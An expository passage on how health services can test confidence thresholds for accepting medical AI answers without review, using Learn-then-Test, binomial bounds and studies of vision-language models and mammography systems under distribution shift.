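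For thresholds between two-thirds and 1, the model's raw probability had an average EURO of 0.54 on MMLU. Recalibrating that probability raised the average to 0.74, and a probe on a late layer reached 0.80. The recalibrated probability and the probe both had a calibration error of 0.07, measured with a version of ECE without bins. Comparing calibration error alone would therefore not have shown the probe's advantage.

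This is a reason to test probes on medical answers, but it doesn't establish how well they would perform there. The figures are averages over all 57 subjects, and the thresholds start at 0.67, far below what most clinical uses would require.

### Exam questions and clinical use

The error rates above come from exam questions, research abstracts or published cases, and none come from patient care. Multiple-choice questions are easier because the right answer is among the options. On DiagnosisArena, OpenAI's o1 model chose the right diagnosis from a list in 61.9% of cases but produced it without a list in only 31.1%, according to figures that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite from the benchmark's developers. Confidence measured on multiple-choice questions therefore may not apply when a model has to produce the diagnosis itself.

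Exam questions usually contain all the information needed to answer them, whereas a patient's record may not. MetaMedQA includes 100 questions about an organ that doesn't exist. Jev chose an ordinary medical answer for 52 of them and GPT-6 Sol for 63, although "I don't know or cannot answer" was among the options. Neither model's prompt warned that some questions might be unanswerable, and earlier models did much better on MetaMedQA with such a warning.

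Medical benchmarks may understate how often a model's confident answers are wrong. Many have been public for years, so models may have seen the questions and answers in training. A model that has memorized an answer will probably be both right and confident, but it would not have that advantage on a new patient's case.

The error rate among accepted answers also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a service uses Jev with a threshold of 0.90, and its questions resemble either the licensing exam or the DiagnosisArena cases. If all of them resemble the exam, 1.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. If half resemble the DiagnosisArena cases, 6.2% are wrong, even though Jev accepts only 17% of those cases. A service with the second mix that tested the threshold only on exam questions would expect fewer than a third of the errors it let through.

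Finally, a benchmark counts every wrong answer equally, whether the model chose the wrong enzyme in a biochemistry question or a drug that would harm the patient. Two models that each get 2% of their most confident answers wrong could therefore carry very different risks.

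## Setting a threshold for accepting medical answers without review

In the tests above, answers that a model scored at 0.90 or higher were wrong anywhere from 1.7% to 24% of the time. A health service therefore can't copy a threshold from a benchmark or take the score at face value. It has to test thresholds on graded answers to its own questions, and it needs enough of them to rule out a lucky sample. The procedure has six steps:

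1. Choose a tolerance $t$, the highest acceptable error rate among unreviewed answers, and a failure probability $d$, the acceptable chance of ending up with a threshold that exceeds $t$. A common choice is $d = 0.05$, which gives a confidence level of 95%.
2. Draw a random sample of local questions, have the model answer them, and grade the answers.
3. Fix a list of candidate thresholds.
4. For each candidate, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and test whether the true error rate could be above $t$.
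5. Keep the lowest threshold that passes, since it accepts the most answers. If none passes, send every answer to review.
6. Repeat the procedure when the model, the prompt, the patients, the equipment or the kind of question changes.

Choosing the tolerance is a clinical decision that statistics can't settle. The score can come from a probe, a prompt or token probabilities. With a score that predicts correctness poorly, the service can accept fewer answers, but the guarantee still holds.

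### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that the true error rate among accepted answers is above $t$. If the candidate accepts $n$ graded answers and $E$ of them are wrong, the p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors when the true rate is exactly $t$:

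$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{E}\binom{n}{k}\,t^k(1-t)^{n-k}$$

A single threshold passes if $p \le d$. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If 100 unrelated thresholds all had error rates just above the limit, about five would pass at $d = 0.05$. Real thresholds overlap, because a lower one accepts everything a higher one does, but the risk remains. The Bonferroni correction divides $d$ by the number of thresholds tried, so each of 100 thresholds needs $p \le 0.0005$. The chance that any bad threshold passes is then at most 5%.

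The resulting guarantee for the chosen threshold $\hat\tau$ is

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{risk}(\hat\tau) \le t\bigr] \ge 1 - d$$

The probability is over the random sampling of the graded answers. If many hospitals followed the procedure with $d = 0.05$, at most about one in twenty would end up with a threshold that lets through too many errors. The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same population as the graded ones, and it doesn't mean that any particular answer is right.

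Some methods compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate and keep the most permissive threshold whose limit is no higher than $t$. *COIN* (2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson limit, which comes from the same binomial calculation. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) allows either that limit or one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but requires many more accepted answers when errors are rare. With one threshold, no errors and $d = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 accepted answers to support a 5% limit, about ten times as many as Clopper–Pearson.

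### How many accepted answers a limit requires

If none of the $n$ accepted answers is wrong, the p-value is $(1-t)^n$, so the threshold passes when

$$(1-t)^n \le d$$

For a 5% limit with $d = 0.05$, the minimum number of accepted answers is 59, because $0.95^{58}$ is 0.051 and $0.95^{59}$ is 0.048. The table gives the minimum for other cases.

| Tolerance | One threshold, no errors | One threshold, one error | One threshold, two errors | 100 thresholds, no errors |
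|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 757 |

Trying 100 thresholds instead of one multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.5, while lowering the error limit from 5% to 1% multiplies it by about five. These numbers are also optimistic because they assume the sample contains no errors. If 0.5% of accepted answers are wrong, which is well within a 1% limit, only about 2% of samples of 757 answers would contain no errors. Most services with that error rate would need more labels to show that they meet the limit.

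In the earlier licensing-exam results, Jev gave 877 answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 15 of them were wrong. These results support an upper limit of about 2.6% on the error rate for such answers if 0.90 was the only threshold tested, or about 3.7% if it was one of 100.

The counts include only accepted answers. If a threshold accepts 20% of answers, a service that grades a random sample needs to grade about 3,800 answers to get 757 accepted ones. It can avoid much of this grading by scoring the answers first and grading only those above the lowest candidate threshold, because none of the tests use answers below it.

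Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction for testing many thresholds. The service tests the strictest threshold first, then more permissive ones, using the full $d$ each time and stopping at the first failure. The counts for a single threshold then apply. The service must fix the order before seeing the labels, and the first threshold must accept enough answers. If it accepts only 40, it can't pass at a 5% tolerance even without errors, and the procedure ends with no threshold accepted.

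### Checking whether a tolerance is attainable

A simple calculation can rule out some tolerances before any testing. Suppose the model is wrong on a share $m$ of all questions, and $m$ is above $t$. A perfect score would accept every right answer and then add wrong ones until they made up a share $t$ of the total. The accepted share would be $(1-m)/(1-t)$, so the share sent to review is at least

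$$1 - \frac{1-m}{1-t} = \frac{m-t}{1-t}$$

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) recommends first computing the minimum share of answers that must go to review, because no confidence score or amount of data can lower it. A model that is wrong on 39% of questions must send at least 24% of its answers to review at a tolerance of 20%, and at least 36% at a tolerance of 5%. Real confidence scores rank some wrong answers above right ones, so they require more review than this minimum.

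### Nine estimators on medical images

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, applied Learn-then-Test to questions about medical images. They used five open vision-language models, which take an image as well as text: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-14B, Gemma-3-27B, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and DeepSeek-VL2. The questions came from three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Average accuracy |
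|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | CT, MRI and X-ray images, in English and Chinese | 2,094 | 60.9% |
| GMAI-MMBench | Multiple choice, over 40 clinical tasks | 21,748 | 47.2% |
| PATH-VQA | Pathology images | 6,111 | 39.5% |

Half of each benchmark served as a pool of local labels and the other half as the test set. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and no clinician checked the labels. It agreed with a non-expert annotator on 96.5% of a free-text sample, and nearly all of its mistakes in that sample were right answers that it marked wrong.

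Two of the nine estimators use token probabilities, one by averaging their logarithms and the other by computing their entropy. Three query the model again: P(True), a stated confidence from 0 to 100, and Prompt Ensemble, which averages confidence over a question and ten paraphrases. The other four are probes, including SAPLMA and CCPS, which were introduced earlier. InternalInspector applies a convolutional network to internal states from many layers, and BICR learns from the contrast between the real image and a blank one. Each probe was trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and no medical labels.

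The main measure is certified coverage, which is the share of test answers above a threshold that passed the test, or zero if no threshold passed. The tests used $d = 0.05$ and 100 candidate thresholds, each of which had to accept at least 30 labelled answers. The table gives results for one threshold shared by all five models, at a tolerance of 20%.

| Estimator | SLAKE, AUROC | SLAKE, ECE | SLAKE, certified | GMAI-MMBench, AUROC | GMAI-MMBench, certified |
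|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 0.659 | n/a | 11.5% | 0.626 | 7.1% |
| Token entropy | 0.658 | n/a | 11.5% | 0.625 | 7.1% |
| P(True) | 0.646 | 0.240 | 9.9% | 0.617 | 0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.632 | 0.301 | 0% | 0.557 | 0% |
| Prompt Ensemble | 0.634 | 0.150 | 3.6% | 0.608 | 0% |
| SAPLMA | 0.628 | 0.129 | 0% | 0.580 | 0% |
| InternalInspector | 0.681 | 0.031 | 7.6% | 0.603 | 0% |
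| CCPS | 0.543 | 0.177 | 0% | 0.523 | 0% |
| BICR | 0.695 | 0.203 | 6.0% | 0.627 | 2.1% |

On PATH-VQA, no estimator certified anything.

Neither AUROC nor ECE predicted certified coverage. On SLAKE, InternalInspector was by far the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.031, and BICR ranked answers best, but the plain token signals had higher certified coverage than either. On GMAI-MMBench, BICR and token entropy had almost the same AUROC, yet token entropy had more than three times the certified coverage. Both measures average over all answers, while certification depends only on the number of errors near the top of the ranking.

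Small differences in certified coverage are unreliable, however. Learn-then-Test assumes that the candidate thresholds don't depend on the labelled answers used to test them, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues first took theirs from those answers' scores. When they took the thresholds from a separate tenth of the questions instead, BICR's coverage on SLAKE rose from 6.0% to 7.7%, and Prompt Ensemble's fell from 3.6% to zero. A service can avoid the problem by using unlabelled questions to set the candidate thresholds.

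The shared threshold also hides large differences between models. With its own threshold and its best estimator, each of the three most accurate models on SLAKE could have about half of its answers accepted (48% to 55%). LLaVA-NeXT-13B, which answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, could have none of its answers accepted.

### Retraining the probe or testing the threshold

A service with a fixed number of labels can use all of them to test thresholds for an existing score, or use some to retrain the probe on medical answers. Retraining may improve the ranking but leaves fewer labels for the test. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared using all the labels to test thresholds with using half to train a new probe and half to test its thresholds.

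With 1,000 SLAKE labels and a shared threshold, BICR certified 37.6% of answers after retraining, compared with 6.8% before it. InternalInspector certified 18.4%, compared with 7.7%. Token entropy, the best score without retraining, reached 11.3%. Retraining also helped on the other benchmarks, with 2,500 labels. On GMAI-MMBench, certified coverage was 9.3% for retrained BICR and 5.0% for token entropy. On PATH-VQA, it was 11.4% and 9.9% for the two retrained probes, and zero when testing thresholds without retraining.

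For a single model, whether testing thresholds alone or retraining worked better depended on how good the existing score was and how many labels there were. The table shows BICR's certified coverage on SLAKE, averaged over five random samples of labels. Each cell gives the figure for testing thresholds alone, then the figure for retraining.

| Model | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
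| InternVL3.5-14B | 3.6% / 11.3% | 5.7% / 43.0% | 30.5% / 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.5% / 0% | 48.7% / 5.1% | 54.1% / 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.4% / 0% | 15.0% / 18.9% | 38.2% / 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4.2% | 4.4% / 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| All five, shared threshold | 0% / 0% | 0% / 9.8% | 6.8% / 37.6% |

With 500 labels, Qwen3-VL-8B did far better with the threshold alone, at 48.7% compared with 5.1%. This is because, under the binomial calculation, a threshold tested on fewer answers needs a lower error rate to pass. For single models, Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a slightly stricter rule than the formula above. Under that rule, at a 20% tolerance, a threshold that accepts half of 500 labelled answers passes with up to 28 errors among those 250, or 11.2%. If half the labels go to retraining, the threshold accepts only 125 answers and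 passes with at most 9 errors, or 7.2%. Retraining therefore has to cut the error rate among accepted answers by more than a third just to make up for the lost labels.

Retraining starts to help with fewer total labels when it uses a smaller share of them. With 500 SLAKE labels and a shared threshold, using a quarter for retraining certified 14.5% of answers on average, and a threshold passed in four of the five samples. Using half certified 9.8%, and a threshold passed in only two samples. With 1,000 labels, using half certified the most answers, 37.6%, compared with 32.1% for a quarter and 26.9% for three quarters.

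Recalibrating with the same labels takes less work, but it raised coverage less. Fitting Platt scaling separately for each model raised BICR's coverage to 15.0% because it put the five models' scores on a common scale. It would not raise coverage for a service that runs one model, since it leaves the ranking of that model's answers unchanged.

A service can try both approaches on its own labels and keep the one that accepts more answers. Choosing between them afterwards means testing more thresholds, so each approach should get half of $d$. With 100 candidate thresholds per approach, a threshold then qualifies only if $p \le 0.00025$.

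### Why stricter limits failed

At a 10% tolerance, a shared threshold passed only once, in one of five samples, when a quarter of 1,000 SLAKE labels were used for retraining. None passed on any benchmark without retraining or with an even split. Some single models did better. On SLAKE, InternVL3.5-14B averaged 26.9% coverage after retraining, and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 21.6% without retraining. At a 5% tolerance, no threshold passed in any of the 462 combinations of model, estimator, benchmark and number of labels.

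This failure is partly due to the small number of labels. Under the stricter rule for single models, a threshold needs at least 168 accepted answers to pass at 5%, even with no errors. Retraining left 500 labels for the test, so a threshold would have to accept at least a third of the answers. The models were also too inaccurate, with even the best wrong on 28% of SLAKE questions. The result therefore doesn't show that a 5% limit is out of reach for medical answers in general. Jev's 15 errors in 877 accepted exam answers would pass at 5% with 100 thresholds, though its results on harder cases would not.

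These limits also count all errors equally. Khanmohammadi and colleagues checked how much this matters by sorting question types into three levels of potential harm, which a language model drafted and they reviewed. With equal weights and the best threshold in hindsight, BICR could accept 34.6% of SLAKE answers at a 20% error rate. With weights of 1, 3 and 9 for the low, middle and high levels, it could accept only 19.9% of the weighted workload. High-harm questions made up 14.9% of the dataset but 5.3% of the accepted answers, so BICR mostly saved review of questions with less potential for harm.

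### Testing groups of questions separately

A single test can fail because it mixes groups with very different error rates. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer each question from MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, eight times. When the answers disagreed, the software retrieved medical documents and tried again. All eight first answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those shared answers were wrong. Self-consistency can't rank these 746 answers because their agreement is identical.

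Their score for these unanimous answers combines two signals. The first is whether the eight explanations support each other. The second is how many of the eight new answers still match the original after the software retrieves evidence against it. With this evidence, the majority answer changed more often when the original was wrong than when it was right. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.685.

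Learn-then-Test found no passing threshold at any error tolerance from 5% to 20% when it treated all the questions as one group. When applied only to unanimous answers, it accepted 55% of them at a 15% tolerance, and 9.0% of the accepted answers were wrong. This is a modest result, because the error rate among all unanimous answers was already below 15%. Wang and colleagues then enlarged the calibration set to 875 unanimous answers. At a 10% tolerance, the procedure now accepted 22% of unanimous answers with an error rate of 6.5%, which is better evidence that the score works.

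Combining labels from two sources can also do harm. Pooling the unanimous answers from MedQA with those from a second medical benchmark, where 17.7% were wrong, left no threshold that passed at any tolerance. A service that handles several kinds of question should therefore test each kind separately, and divide $d$ among them if a single guarantee must cover them all.

### Thresholds chosen without a test

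Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the shortcut of picking the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate is within the tolerance often fails on new questions. At a 20% tolerance, the error rate on new questions exceeded the tolerance in 409 of 778 cases. Among thresholds that passed Learn-then-Test, it did so in 1 of 210 cases, where it was 20.3%. At a 10% tolerance, the shortcut failed in 350 of 514 cases and Learn-then-Test in none of 34.

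The shortcut fails about half the time because it picks the threshold where the observed error rate just reaches the limit. The true error rate there is about as likely to be above the limit as below it, and searching many thresholds favours those whose samples happened to contain few errors. The test avoids this by requiring the observed rate to be below the limit by a margin, which is also why it often returns no threshold.

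A fixed cutoff is no safer. Accepting every answer that a probe scored at 0.8 or higher led to error rates above 20% in 12 of the 28 cases where any answer reached that score. The worst error rate was 72.3%, for LLaVA-NeXT-13B on PATH-VQA. Using a larger model doesn't make raw confidence scores reliable either. Byun and colleagues measured confidence by repeated sampling and found that Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence on medical images was 0.954, while it was right 65% of the time.

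### Related answers counted as independent

The binomial formula assumes that the graded answers are independent, but all five models answered every SLAKE question, and several of them tend to get the same difficult questions wrong.

For the shared thresholds, Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore computed the error rate among the accepted answers to each question and tested the average of these rates. BICR certified 6.0% of SLAKE answers this way. Treating every answer as independent raised this share to 26.9%, but the guarantee no longer held, and the average error rate on test questions rose from 9.1% to 20.9%, slightly above the limit.

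Questions about the same image are related too. SLAKE has 180 images, with an average of 11.6 questions each, and every test image also appeared among the labelled questions. The guarantee therefore applies to new questions about images already in the labelled set. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted each image as one unit, the coverage of BICR with 1,000 labels fell from 6.8% to zero without retraining and from 37.6% to 30.6% with retraining. In a hospital, the right unit would usually be the patient, since several questions about one patient may depend on the same missing or misleading information.

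### A classifier that sees only the question

Retraining might teach a probe which kinds of question a model usually gets right without teaching it to recognise a good answer. To test this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier on the benchmark's category labels and word frequencies in the question, without the image or the answer. The table compares this classifier with BICR at the largest number of labels, giving AUROC and then certified coverage at a 20% tolerance.

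| Score | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR, not retrained | 0.695, 6.8% | 0.627, 0.4% | 0.589, 0% |
| Question text only | 0.786, 13.3% | 0.688, 0% | 0.782, 0% |
| Question text and original BICR | 0.813, 29.2% | 0.705, 0% | 0.795, 1.0% |
| BICR, retrained | 0.835, 37.6% | 0.723, 9.3% | 0.831, 11.4% |

The text classifier ranked answers better than the original probe on all three benchmarks. Adding the original probe's score to the classifier brought its AUROC to within 0.04 of the retrained probe's on every benchmark. But the combination certified 8.4 percentage points fewer answers than retrained BICR on SLAKE, and almost none on the other two benchmarks. Retrained BICR therefore used information about the most reliable answers that is not in the question alone. The case for retraining InternalInspector is weaker, because on SLAKE its original score combined with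 the question text certified 24.1% of answers, compared with 18.4% for the retrained probe.

Another test checked whether confidence falls when an answer doesn't depend on the image. The models generally use the images, since they lost 61% of their right answers when a blank image replaced the real one. But some answers on GMAI-MMBench stayed the same when unrelated photographs replaced the medical image. These answers were right slightly less often, so a well-calibrated score should have been 1.7 points lower for them on average. P(True) was 1.4 points lower. None of the trained probes' scores were significantly lower, before or after retraining.

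A threshold can pass Learn-then-Test even when the score it uses mostly reflects the type of question, because the test depends only on the error rate. Such a score would be less useful for finding wrong answers within one type of question. The threshold is also likely to fail if the mix of questions changes.

### When patients, scanners or questions change

A threshold can stop working when the data change, as happened in a study of breast screening. The AI system in the study scores mammograms instead of answering questions, but it uses a threshold in the same way. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set the threshold for Google's system with data from 2016 and ran it at two British screening services in 2023, without letting it affect care. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further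 tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The system's rates were above target, so the team reset the threshold after about two weeks. Its AUROC, which measures only how well it ranks cases, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so checking AUROC alone would have missed the problem.

Equipment can have the same effect. In the older data, the system flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested another system on three devices in Switzerland, where the best thresholds were 16, 30 and 37 on a scale of 0 to 100. With a shared threshold of 23, the system flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from the Siemens device but only 5.0% of those from the Philips device, where it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had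 found. With the Philips device's own threshold, it still missed 8.

A change in the questions can be hard to notice because uncertainty scores may barely move. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, tested eight uncertainty measures on 12 vision-language models. They replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions about medical images with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, but average uncertainty hardly changed, so a threshold set on the original questions would still have accepted many of the answers. Uncertainty on the original question did help predict which answers would fail after the change. A service could use such a stress test to find fragile answers before it sets a threshold.

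Adjusting the threshold automatically may not solve the problem. Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate on the new data exceeded the tolerance. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of them, and so did a method that adjusts the threshold after each graded answer, at all seven adjustment speeds tested. The adaptive method worked much better when the data changed gradually, cutting the share of missed targets from 60% to 4% in one test.

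A service can check a threshold already in use by regularly grading a random sample of accepted answers. Because only one threshold is being tested, 59 answers without an error again support a 5% limit. The service should fix the sample size in advance, because checking after every answer and stopping when the results look good makes a false pass more likely. Continuous checking requires a test designed for it. Kotte tried one on the same 16 transfers, and it correctly certified none of them.
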